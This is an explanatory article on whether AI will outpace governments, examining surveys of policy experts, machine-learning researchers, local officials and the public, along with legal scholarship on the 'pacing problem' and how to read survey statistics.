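# Will AI outpace governments? What surveys of experts, company insiders and the public show

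## What does it mean to ask whether AI will outpace governments?

Artificial intelligence (AI) will outpace governments if AI systems gain new abilities faster than legislatures, regulators, courts and other public institutions adapt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

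The same review gives an example of the trouble this can cause. Some current rules use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a system, to decide which developers must manage risks. Developers have since learned to improve a system by letting it calculate for longer while it answers, and a threshold on training compute may miss that gain entirely.

Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. The term refers to different systems every year, so a question about frontier AI in 2035 concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Survey organizations have asked policy experts, AI researchers, company employees, forecasters and the general public about versions of the claim that AI will outpace governments. Their answers are hard to compare because both the questions and the respondents differ.

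### An old worry about law

Legal scholars call this worry about technology in general the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that new technologies develop ever faster while the legal means of overseeing them are, if anything, slowing down, with legislation in gridlock, rulemaking rigid and court cases slow. Marchant expected obsolete rules for some problems and no meaningful oversight for others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, describes lawmakers as having to choose between regulating before they have the facts and doing nothing. Careful drafting does not always solve the problem. Congress tried to make the US Copyright Act of 1976 technology-neutral, but home video recorders and digital streaming still led to disputes that its drafters had not foreseen.

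Bennett Moses disputes the idea that law and technology are in a race. *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (Bennett Moses, 2003) argues that people who say the law can't keep up rarely define keeping up, and that most inventions require little change in the law. Killing someone with a newly designed device, for example, is still murder. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) adds that the race metaphor treats law and technology as if each stood at a measurable stage of progress. Bennett Moses still identifies four real kinds of problem. A technology may need its own law, make it unclear how an existing rule applies, cause a rule to cover or miss conduct its drafters never considered, or remove the reason the rule existed.

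On this view, the speed of adaptation is the rate at which lawmakers and judges resolve such problems, whether through statutes or court rulings. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract takes effect if one side accepts it by telex, a machine that sends typed messages over a wire. Under existing precedent, different rules applied to the telephone and the post. The court chose the telephone rule, so the law adapted without any action by Parliament. A survey respondent who takes "government" to mean only new legislation will not count this kind of adaptation.

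### Measuring the two speeds

Even the technical side is hard to measure. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, can rank AI systems, but nobody knows how much ability separates a score of 40 percent from a score of 60. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organization METR, proposed a scale with a more natural unit, the time horizon. The researchers timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

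Governments mostly respond to what people do with AI, though, and that changes at a different pace from the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technical progress is easier to predict than AI's effects on society, and that this makes AI harder for policymakers to deal with. If they are right, a forecaster could predict every technical milestone correctly and still have little idea what regulators will face.

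How far institutions lag behind AI depends largely on whether the delay is counted from when a technology arrives, when someone notices a harm, or when a legislator introduces a bill. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, counts from a measurable change in deployment to a response able to deal with the consequences. It distinguishes an observational lag (officials cannot yet see what is happening), an institutional lag (they can see it, but their institutions are poorly suited to act), and a distributive lag (help comes too late for the people who lose out). A regulator can therefore handle every case it receives quickly and still be far behind, if it receives only a small share of cases.

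Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, measured the time from proposal to enactment. They studied 684 US federal documents about AI, some enacted and some only proposed, and found that several of the enacted ones took more than a year to pass. The slowest of their examples took 664 days. By comparison, they noted, fewer than 100 days separated OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. International rules are even slower. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contrasts negotiations that last years with AI systems that change monthly or even weekly.

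A wide gap between release dates and enactment dates is evidence that AI and legislation move at different speeds, but it doesn't show how much harm goes unaddressed in the meantime. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks within reach of AI would double about six times in 664 days, growing more than sixtyfold between a bill's proposal and its enactment. But the bill that took 664 days dealt with a fellowship program for research on rivers and floods and mentioned AI as a possible research priority, so nobody was waiting for it as a safeguard. The collection also leaves out most general laws, such as those on fraud or product safety, that cover AI without naming it.

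People can agree with the claim for opposite reasons, because it concerns both how fast AI will advance and how fast governments can respond. A software engineer might consider the government reasonably competent but think that AI will transform most office work within three years and that no legislature could move that fast. A retired legislative aide might expect AI to improve slowly but have watched one technology bill after another die in committee. Both would tell a pollster that government will fall behind. Only the engineer would change that answer if AI progress stalled.

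They might also disagree about whether falling behind is bad. *Law Proofing the Future* concludes that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it", because hasty rules create their own dangers. A reader who agrees could expect governments to fall far behind AI and welcome it.

### Five kinds of survey question

Few surveys ask about the speed of AI and the speed of governments together. Much of what people quote as evidence comes from questions about related topics. The example questions below are invented, but each represents a common type.

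| Kind of question | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Keeping pace | "Ten years from now, will your country's regulators and courts have kept up with AI, or fallen behind?" |
| Preferred speed | "Should companies develop AI faster than they do now, more slowly, or at about the same speed?" |
| Extent of regulation | "Do the current rules on AI go too far, not far enough, or are they about right?" |
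| Dated forecast | "In what year will an AI system first run a small company for twelve months without human help?" |
| Trust in government | "How much do you trust the national government to regulate AI well?" |

Only the question of whether governments will keep pace with AI addresses the claim itself. *AI and the Next Global Order*, a questionnaire from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, includes it, for example. An answer shows whether the respondent expects a gap, but not whether the cause is fast technology or slow government, as the engineer and the aide illustrate. The question also groups together institutions that may do very differently. A financial regulator might cope well while the courts are overwhelmed.

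How fast people want AI to develop is a separate question from whether they think governments are keeping up. Someone can want slower development because they worry about jobs or schools, yet believe that regulators are coping perfectly well. An enthusiast who wants faster development may think the government is hopeless. Pollsters often ask instead whether AI is developing "too fast", which combines a perception of speed with a judgment about it and lets respondents decide what AI is too fast for. Some will be thinking of regulators, others of their own children.

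Questions about the extent of regulation are more directly about government, but they measure opinions on the amount of regulation and reveal little about its timing. A respondent who answers "not far enough" may think that legislators were too slow, or that they had plenty of time and chose not to act, perhaps because companies lobbied them. An informed answer also requires some knowledge of the current rules, which many people lack.

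Unlike the others, dated forecasts can eventually be checked against events. But most concern only what AI will be able to do, which is half of the claim, and a small change in how a survey describes the milestone can move the answers by years. Better evidence would come from asking the same people when AI will have a particular capability and when a law dealing with it will be in force. If most respondents put the law later, they expect AI to outpace government in that one respect.

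Trust in government is the measure furthest from the claim that AI will outpace governments. It reflects people's views of a government's competence and motives, and often their party loyalty, so answers can shift after an election even when nothing about AI or its regulation has changed. Some people distrust a government because they fear it will regulate too soon, or to its own advantage, so low trust does not imply that they expect it to be slow.

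Within each type, answers can also change with how a question is worded or which options it offers, which is called a framing effect. For example, adding a "don't know" option leads people who would otherwise have guessed to choose it.

### The people who answer

Policy experts work professionally on government, law, security or international affairs, with or without technical training in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* surveyed a group with inside knowledge of the American state, including former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. A panel of international law professors would also count as policy experts, but might see quite different obstacles.

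Machine-learning researchers publish technical work on AI, at a university or a company. They are experts in the technology, and often in only a narrow part of it. A specialist in medical imaging may know no more about how a bill becomes law than a well-read layperson does.

Company insiders are current or recent employees of a company that builds frontier AI. They may see systems before the public does, but they also earn salaries and often hold shares that depend on the technology. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on subjects far from AI. Surveyors include them for their skill at judging probabilities. In a survey, the general public means respondents whom the pollster has chosen or weighted to represent a country's adults.

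These groups overlap. A scientist who publishes papers while working at an AI company is both a researcher and an insider, and an official who forecasts as a hobby could be both a policy expert and a superforecaster. Even CFR's questionnaire for a study of international order has boxes for respondents who do AI research or work at an AI lab. If a third of the "experts" in one survey are company employees, comparing experts with insiders can hide a difference between the two groups, because some insiders are counted as experts.

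### Reading the numbers

Pollsters cannot ask everyone, so they ask a sample. In a random sample, people are invited by chance, which allows a thousand people to represent a whole country. Pollsters then usually weight the answers. For example, if graduates make up half of the sample but a third of the population, each graduate's answer counts for less.

The margin of error measures how far a survey result might be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95 in 100 such samples will land within that distance of the true figure. With an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 people and almost 10 for 100 people. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The formula doesn't account for errors caused by misleading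 questions, and it has little meaning when organizers invite experts they know of, since there is no complete list of policy experts to draw from at random.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. Suppose a team invites 10,000 researchers, 2,000 start the questionnaire and 1,500 finish it. The rate is 20 percent if the team counts everyone who started, or 15 percent if it counts only those who finished. A low rate skews the results when people who answer hold different views from those who don't, which is called non-response bias. For example, researchers who worry about AI might be more willing to spend twenty minutes on a survey about its risks. Inviting another 10,000 people in the same way would not correct this bias.

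Forecasting surveys usually report a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people expect a milestone in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2045 and 2100, the median is 2032, while the average is 2047 because the one distant date raises it. Extreme answers have little effect on a median, but a median can hide a deep split. If 51 people give an event a 1 percent chance and 49 give it a 50 percent chance, the median is 1 percent.

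## Do policy experts expect public institutions to keep up?

Most foreign policy specialists do not expect public institutions to keep up with AI, judging by the most direct survey on the question. Between April 30 and June 16, 2026, CFR asked its members and partner institutes how well public institutions will have kept pace with AI by 2035. Only 5 percent of respondents expected them to keep up. That is only about twelve people, and the question can be read in several ways, but only a very different panel could have produced a majority with that view. Other polls of policy experts and officials cover either how fast AI is moving or how ready institutions are, but not both, and their results are more mixed.

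### The question about 2035

CFR asked how well domestic institutions in different countries, such as regulatory bodies, courts and civic infrastructure, will have kept pace with AI capabilities by 2035. Respondents chose one of five answers: badly lagging, mostly lagging, neither lagging nor keeping pace, mostly keeping pace, or broadly keeping pace.

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal published only one figure from these answers, the 5 percent. It presumably combines the two favorable answers, although they do not say so. They gave no shares for "badly lagging", "mostly lagging" or the middle answer, so the other 95 percent need not all be pessimists. If 30 percent chose the middle answer, for example, 65 percent would have predicted a lag. Without those shares, readers also cannot tell how far behind the pessimists expect institutions to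 be. The difference matters because regulators who are mostly lagging might manage with more staff and money, whereas badly lagging ones might need a different kind of law.

When CFR publicized the result, it turned the prediction about 2035 into a statement about the present. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, a shorter article by Brandt and Segal for general readers, has the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing", and its introduction says almost all respondents agree that governments are already falling behind. The body of the article correctly gives the 5 percent as a forecast. CFR didn't ask how institutions were doing in 2026, so the survey doesn't show what share of experts think governments are failing now. A respondent might think regulators are coping tolerably today but expect them to be far behind in nine years, when AI may do things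 that nobody has yet had to regulate, or think they are hopelessly slow today but expect a burst of legislation to close the gap. Brandt and Segal also compare the 5 percent with a March 2026 poll in which 74 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, but that poll question was about the extent of regulation, not whether institutions will keep up.

Even as a forecast, the wording is ambiguous. An institution that lags until 2033 and then catches up could be counted as keeping pace "by 2035" or not. Respondents also had to give a single answer covering all countries. Someone who expects Singapore's regulators to do well and most others to do badly could reasonably choose any of the three middle answers. There will also be no agreed way to score the forecasts in 2035. By contrast, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of forecasting surveys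 that began in 2025, collects predictions that can be checked against later events.

CFR asked how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035, but not how quickly AI will advance. Respondents disagreed sharply about the number of actors. According to Brandt and Segal, 46 percent expected the ability to remain with a few actors, and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 10 percent placed themselves near the midpoint. People with opposite expectations about the AI industry therefore seem to agree that institutions will not keep up with it. Some may expect a few companies too powerful to regulate, and others may expect too many developers to monitor.

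### About twelve people

CFR received 362 responses, many of them incomplete. Brandt and Segal report that 237 people addressed all four sections of the questionnaire and 119 answered only the first two. The question about institutions is in the third section. The other six responses fit neither description, so between 237 and 243 people could have answered that question. Five percent of 237 is about 12 people.

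A margin of error means little here, because CFR didn't draw a random sample. It emailed its individual and corporate members and the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes around the world. Brandt and Segal do not report how many people were invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate. For a random sample of 237 and a share of 5 percent, the margin-of-error formula would give 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/237), or about 2.8 percentage points, for a range of roughly 2 to 8 percent. That formula works poorly for shares close to zero, so statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval, which cannot fall below zero and would give roughly 3 to 9 percent.

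The 119 people who stopped early, a third of all respondents, might have been more optimistic than those who finished. If 20 percent of them had expected institutions to keep pace, four times the published rate, they would add 24 optimists to the original 12, for a total of 36 out of 356, or 10 percent. For the share to reach 25 percent, about two thirds of those who stopped early would have had to be optimists, which is hard to believe. The result could still be wrong if the people CFR invited, or those who chose to open the questionnaire, are more pessimistic than other policy experts.

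The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Just before the item on institutions, respondents ranked the ways in which military AI could escalate a conflict, such as autonomous weapons acting without adequate human control. This may have made some of them more pessimistic when they answered the next question. CFR reports no test of question order, so the size of any effect is unknown.

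### Who answered

Of the 232 respondents who described themselves, 84 percent said they were based in North America, 5 percent in Europe, and 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific. Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa each accounted for less than 1 percent. The answers about institutions "in different countries" therefore largely reflect North American views, and many respondents were probably thinking of the US federal government.

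They were also old by the standards of the AI industry. In Brandt and Segal's figures, 41 percent were 65 or over and only 1 percent were under 35. Some answers varied with age. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected a few actors to dominate frontier AI, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and over. Brandt and Segal published no age breakdown for the question about institutions, and one would reveal little because only a dozen respondents were optimistic.

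The largest professional group, 28 percent, worked in international relations or security studies. Another 17 percent worked in AI or computer science research, 13 percent in government or a multilateral organization, and 9 percent in governance or international law. In a separate question about sector, 10 percent said they worked at private AI labs or infrastructure companies. Seventy-three percent rated their familiarity with international relations at one of the top two levels, and 39 percent did so for technical developments in AI. CFR did not ask how well they knew regulatory agencies or courts, which are the subject of the forecast, and a former ambassador who knows arms control well may know very little about how a consumer protection agency hires engineers.

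The mix of professions could well affect the result. *Whose readiness counts?* (2026), a study of how prepared people think their communities are for AI and robotics, found that computer science and AI specialists rated readiness higher than people without a technical background did on several kinds of challenge. If forecasts about government followed the same pattern, a panel of AI researchers would be more hopeful than CFR's. But participants in that study were rating the resources and support they saw around them, so their ratings cannot be used to correct CFR's figure. The study also warns policymakers not to treat low ratings from non-specialists as hostility to technology, since these people may lack skills or access that the specialists take for granted.

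Respondents elsewhere might have been less sure. In *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), a survey of people in African institutions, nearly half were unsure whether their country's AI regulations were adequate, and only a few considered them adequate. The question was about adequacy rather than speed, and many of these respondents knew little about AI policy. Still, the result shows how uncertain people with a professional interest in the subject can be. CFR's question was compulsory and had no "don't know" option, so respondents without an opinion had to choose one of the five answers, perhaps the middle one, or abandon the survey.

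### International rules and what might change them

CFR's respondents were also pessimistic about international governance. They moved a slider between full coherence, in which all major countries follow common rules with enforcement, and full fragmentation, in which each has its own competing framework. Brandt and Segal reported the scores on a scale from 0 for full fragmentation to 100 for full coherence, the reverse of the scale in the questionnaire. The mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80 percent of the scores were below 50, and 52 percent were below 30.

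These scores come from the first section, which nearly everyone completed, so they are based on more respondents than the 5 percent figure. But they are weaker evidence that AI will outpace governments, because governance can be fragmented without being slow. For example, the United States, China and the European Union could each have alert, well-staffed regulators who enforce incompatible rules. Governance can also be coherent but slow, as it would be if every major country obeyed a treaty that was ten years out of date.

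CFR then asked how each of seven events would change respondents' estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9 percent expected it to have minimal effect. More than 70 percent also expected more coherence from a binding international treaty, though such a treaty is itself a large part of coherence. Respondents were divided on mass protests against AI, with 44 percent expecting more coherence and 35 percent expecting minimal impact. A conflict between the United States and China was the main event that respondents expected to make governance more fragmented, with 53 percent predicting this.

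In the shorter article, Brandt and Segal cite the first of these results as showing that more than 70 percent consider an accident the most likely trigger for change, and they infer that matters will get worse before they improve. The answers do not support this, because respondents were asked what an accident would do if it occurred, not how likely one was or which of the seven events would come first. The result does suggest that many of them expect governments to act together after a disaster. If they are right, institutions will respond to some dangers only after people have been hurt, even if they then move quickly.

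Respondents thought a binding agreement, if one ever emerges, would most likely come from a deal between Washington and Beijing. Three quarters also thought that AI would give non-state groups more leverage over states, and almost 70 percent named frontier labs and large technology firms as most likely to gain the most. A regulator with less leverage might understand a new system well and still be unable to make its developer comply.

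CFR then asked where the gap in adaptation was most likely to cause social or political instability. It named four possibilities: surveillance and disinformation that weaken democracy, courts that cannot deal with harms from AI, AI companies that gain control over their own regulators, and job losses that outrun unemployment insurance and similar protections. Brandt and Segal list all of these except the courts as the top concerns, but don't give shares. The question was worded as if there would be a gap, and everyone had to answer it, so even the dozen people who expected institutions to keep pace had to choose where one would cause instability.

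### Polls about the speed of AI

Two years earlier, UN staff had polled experts on the pace of AI itself for *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The poll, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, ran from May 13 to 25, 2024, and reached 348 experts from 68 countries, half of them from outside the group of mainly Western states. About three quarters reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI or technology, so most were policy experts. Of all respondents, 74 percent expected technical change in AI to accelerate over the following 18 months, compared with the previous three months, and 89 percent expected adoption to accelerate.

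Technical training made little difference to respondents' expectations. Among those who had trained in or developed AI, 71 percent expected faster technical change, compared with 76 percent of the others. The specialists were slightly more likely to expect businesses and governments to adopt the technology, at 94 percent compared with 87 percent.

The poll had no question about whether governments were ready. The claim that the race to develop and deploy AI "defies traditional regulatory systems" came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which cited the two percentages right after it. Those percentages support the claim that experts expected AI to speed up, but the poll did not measure whether they also expected regulators to fall behind.

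The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* reports a more recent survey of a panel similar in makeup to CFR's. In November and December 2025, it polled 447 strategists and foresight specialists in the think tank's network. About half were US citizens, and roughly three quarters were over 50. Fifty-eight percent expected the world to have artificial general intelligence by 2036, which the survey defined as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". If CFR's respondents had similar expectations, most of them were predicting whether courts and regulators could keep up with machines as capable as the people who run those institutions. That would partly explain the 5 percent, even if the respondents didn't have an unusually low opinion of government.

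Yet 56 percent of the strategists expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the decade, and 32 percent did not. The two panels were made up of different people, so the figures do not prove that anyone expects both a lag and a good outcome, though someone could. The strategists had a much lower opinion of international institutions, with 71 percent expecting the United Nations to lose influence by 2036 and 6 percent expecting it to gain. When the Atlantic Council asked which field would see the greatest increase in international cooperation, technology governance came first, at 20 percent. But respondents could choose a field even if they expected only a slight increase there, and technology led partly because climate change had fallen from 49 percent to 19 percent in two years.

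Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how well people, rather than institutions, would cope with AI. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts between December 26, 2025, and February 12, 2026, and 386 (under 10 percent) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Anderson and Rainie call the survey non-scientific because the sample was not random. Of the respondents, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, and 13 percent expected that change in 20 to 30 years. About half expected humans to be somewhat to very resilient, and 45 percent expected them to be only a little resilient or not resilient at all, a far more even split than CFR found for institutions.

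Much of the center's report consists of essays, from which Anderson and Rainie conclude that experts want institutions to lead the response. The essay question was what actions "must we take right now", which invited proposals for reform and gave little opening to writers who thought existing arrangements were adequate. The center's questions didn't suit the most worried respondents either. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who also leads a nonprofit, objected that they assumed humans would still exist. Someone who doubts that humans will survive can't sensibly answer a question that uses a scale of human resilience. Krueger expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless the current course changes, and called for an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

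### Polls about readiness

The United Nations has also measured readiness directly, though only for international bodies. It ran a survey for its *Global Risk Report* from February to May 2024 and kept 1,111 responses, including 83 from official representatives of member states. The rest came mostly from risk experts, academics and civil society organizations. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how well multilateral institutions could identify a risk before it became a serious threat, reduce its likelihood, and limit the damage if it happened. The overall score is the average of the three ratings.

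| Risk | Identify | Reduce | Limit damage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-based event (lowest) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| AI and frontier technology | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| New pandemic | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Climate change inaction (highest) | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Average of all 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

AI scores 4.1, slightly below average and almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Nearly all of the shortfall is in identifying the risk, where AI is half a point below average. On limiting damage, it scores the same as the average. Respondents apparently thought that international bodies would be slow to notice a danger from AI but no worse at dealing with it than with other dangers. This matches the observational lag described earlier.

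The scores are less precise than the size of the survey suggests, because each respondent rated only five of the 28 risks, chosen at random, so about 200 people at most will have rated AI. They had in mind institutions such as the United Nations, not national regulators, and the category included other new technologies. When asked when each risk would begin to harm a large part of humanity, 42 percent chose the next one to seven years for AI and frontier technology, more than for any other risk. The UN released these results in July 2025, more than a year after collecting them. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN policy, the Secretary-General promised a second edition by December 2026 to track how perceptions have changed.

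Outside experts can only guess what officials are ready for, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed officials themselves. It polled elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and again a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The nonprofit CivicPulse drew random samples for both waves, which together produced 1,028 complete responses. The survey has a stronger design than any of the expert polls, but it covers only local government.

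According to the paper's summary, 52 percent of officials disagreed that they "would feel adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position, while 30 percent agreed. The main text puts the share who disagreed at 54 percent. About a third thought their local government was likely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, while 57 percent thought it unlikely.

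The second answer may be more worrying, because officials who feel uninformed can ask for training but have little reason to if they expect never to need it. Local governments elsewhere were already acting. Hatz and colleagues note that Boston and several smaller places had adopted policies on their own use of AI, and that Seattle's guidelines influenced Washington state law. State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, although only 14 became law that year.

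Officials' attitudes changed much faster than that. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023, and among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 percent. The researchers cannot be sure that ChatGPT caused the change, but they think further advances could bring similar jumps in support. A council that now supports regulation still needs someone who can write the rules, and most officials in these surveys did not feel informed enough to decide on them. Some states had begun to address this by setting up working groups to study AI before legislating, which also takes time.

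## What do machine-learning researchers say about the speed of AI and its regulation?

Apparently no large survey has asked machine-learning researchers whether governments will keep pace with AI. Surveys have instead asked whom researchers trust to shape AI, who should regulate it, how much effort society should put into making it safe, and how fast they would like it to advance. Large majorities have wanted more safety research. Researchers disagreed about speed in 2023, with slightly more preferring faster progress than slower. These answers reveal very little about how well researchers expect governments to perform.

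### Trust in governments and companies

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) came closest to asking researchers what they think of governments. In September and October 2019, the team emailed 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

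Each respondent rated five organizations, picked at random from a longer list, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). The question was how much they would trust each organization, if it were "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", to do so in the public's best interests. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored highest, averaging above 2. The European Union averaged 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. National governments and militaries scored relatively low, though respondents trusted the government of the country where they did research more than its military. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively well, and Facebook scored lowest of the American ones.

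Zhang and colleagues explain that they wanted to measure belief in an organization's goodwill and integrity, assuming it was capable. Low trust in governments is therefore not a prediction that they will fall behind. Respondents had to assume that each organization had power over AI, and lacking that power is a large part of being outpaced. A researcher who considered the US government well-meaning but ten years behind should still have given it a high rating.

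The low ratings of armed forces probably reflect worries about their aims. In another part of the survey, 58 percent of those asked strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose targets and fire without further human input. About 31 percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organization took up this work. Respondents who did research in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, although only 56 of them rated it. The American public, which had answered similar questions in 2018, rated the US military much higher than the researchers did, at 1.56, and the United Nations much lower, at 1.06.

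Respondents also rated how important it was, over the next ten years, for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage" issues such as data privacy and the safety of self-driving cars. Almost every issue averaged about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The exception was the risk from competition between the United States and China over AI, which averaged 1.77. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may consider this risk real but doubt that careful management would reduce it. The team did not test that explanation, but if it is right, the low score is the survey's only hint of doubt about what governments can achieve.

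Opinion was clearer on safety research, which the questionnaire described as work to make AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. Sixty-eight percent wanted the tech industry, universities and governments to give it a higher priority. Because the question grouped all three together, the answers don't show whether respondents thought governments in particular were doing too little. Fifty-nine percent also supported a check that needs no legislation. They agreed that research institutions should hold meetings of at least an hour to discuss the ethics of publishing work that could do harm, with the option of holding something back.

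To check for non-response bias, the team looked up the careers of 446 people who had not replied. A third of respondents were still working on a doctorate, compared with a fifth of non-respondents, and 80 percent worked in academia, compared with 68 percent of non-respondents. Respondents had also published less. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of worrying bias overall, but the results give more weight to junior academics than they would if everyone had replied.

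### Who should regulate AI

Axios' *Exclusive survey* dealt with regulation more directly. The news site, the polling firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University polled 213 computer science professors at 65 of the top 100 US programs between July 14 and August 6, 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Many computer scientists work on subjects other than machine learning, so the group only partly overlaps with the researchers in the other surveys.

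When asked who should regulate AI, 37 percent of respondents chose a federal agency, 22 percent a global organization or treaty, 16 percent Congress, 4 percent the White House and 3 percent the private sector. About one in six said that AI shouldn't or can't be regulated. When asked what action would move AI in a positive direction, respondents most often said regulation.

Axios did not report why the professors preferred an agency to Congress. They may have thought Congress too slow, but they may equally have wanted regulators with technical training or distrusted politicians of one party or the other. Only Congress can create a new federal department, so the most popular regulator in the poll would depend on a legislature that few of the professors wanted in charge. Any delay in Congress would also delay the department's first rules.

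About a fifth of the professors were sure that AI would stay under human control. We can infer little about governments from this, because the question was about humans in general, and a company could keep full control of a system that no regulator understands.

### ESPAI and the preferred speed of AI

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the largest survey to ask researchers how fast AI should advance. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023, mainly to collect forecasts about AI's abilities and effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 wave, which drew 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts has apparently published no later wave, so the survey's figures on preferred speed are now three years old.

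The team began with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. That rate includes people who started the survey but didn't finish. About 95 percent of respondents finished, so counting only them would give about 14 percent.

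Grace and colleagues took several steps to limit non-response bias. In a pilot, a small group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than a group offered nothing, so the team offered the money to everyone. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid especially attracting people with strong opinions about the future of AI. Only 10 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which suggests that campaigners did not dominate the responses. Funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which also support work on risks from advanced AI. The team has published the full questionnaire and the anonymized answers, so readers can check them for bias.

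To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to a random subset of the sample. One question asked which pace of global AI progress over the following five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives the answers to one decimal place.

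| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

The median answer was the current speed, with 34.7 percent preferring slower progress and 38.4 percent preferring faster. About two in five of those who wanted faster progress chose "much faster", while only about one in seven of those who wanted slower progress chose "much slower".

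The lead of 3.7 points for faster progress could easily be due to chance. For two shares a and b from the same question in a random sample of n people, the margin of error on the gap between them is 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n). If all 2,778 respondents had answered, the margin would be about 3.2 points, slightly less than the lead. With 671 people, the number who answered some of the survey's other opinion questions, it would be about 6.5 points, well above the lead. The safest conclusion is that the two camps were about the same size.

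Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that less careful competitors would take the lead. Some respondents who preferred slower progress under that assumption might oppose a slowdown by their own country alone. The question also doesn't specify what would cause the change. Progress might slow because of a law, a shortage of chips or a loss of interest among investors, and a researcher could welcome some of these causes but not others.

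Many researchers wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress. In the same survey, 70 percent of the 1,329 people asked said that society should prioritize AI safety research more. Different random groups may have answered the two questions, but if both groups represent the same population, at least 35 percent of researchers held that view without preferring slower progress. Support for prioritizing safety research more had grown from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and then barely changed, even though ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys.

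### How fast the field seems to its own members

Most researchers in the 2023 ESPAI said that progress had sped up in the area of AI where they had worked longest. Sixty percent said the area had advanced faster in the second half of their time there, and 17 percent said the first half. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years, so a typical answer compared roughly 2021 to 2023 with the two and a half years before.

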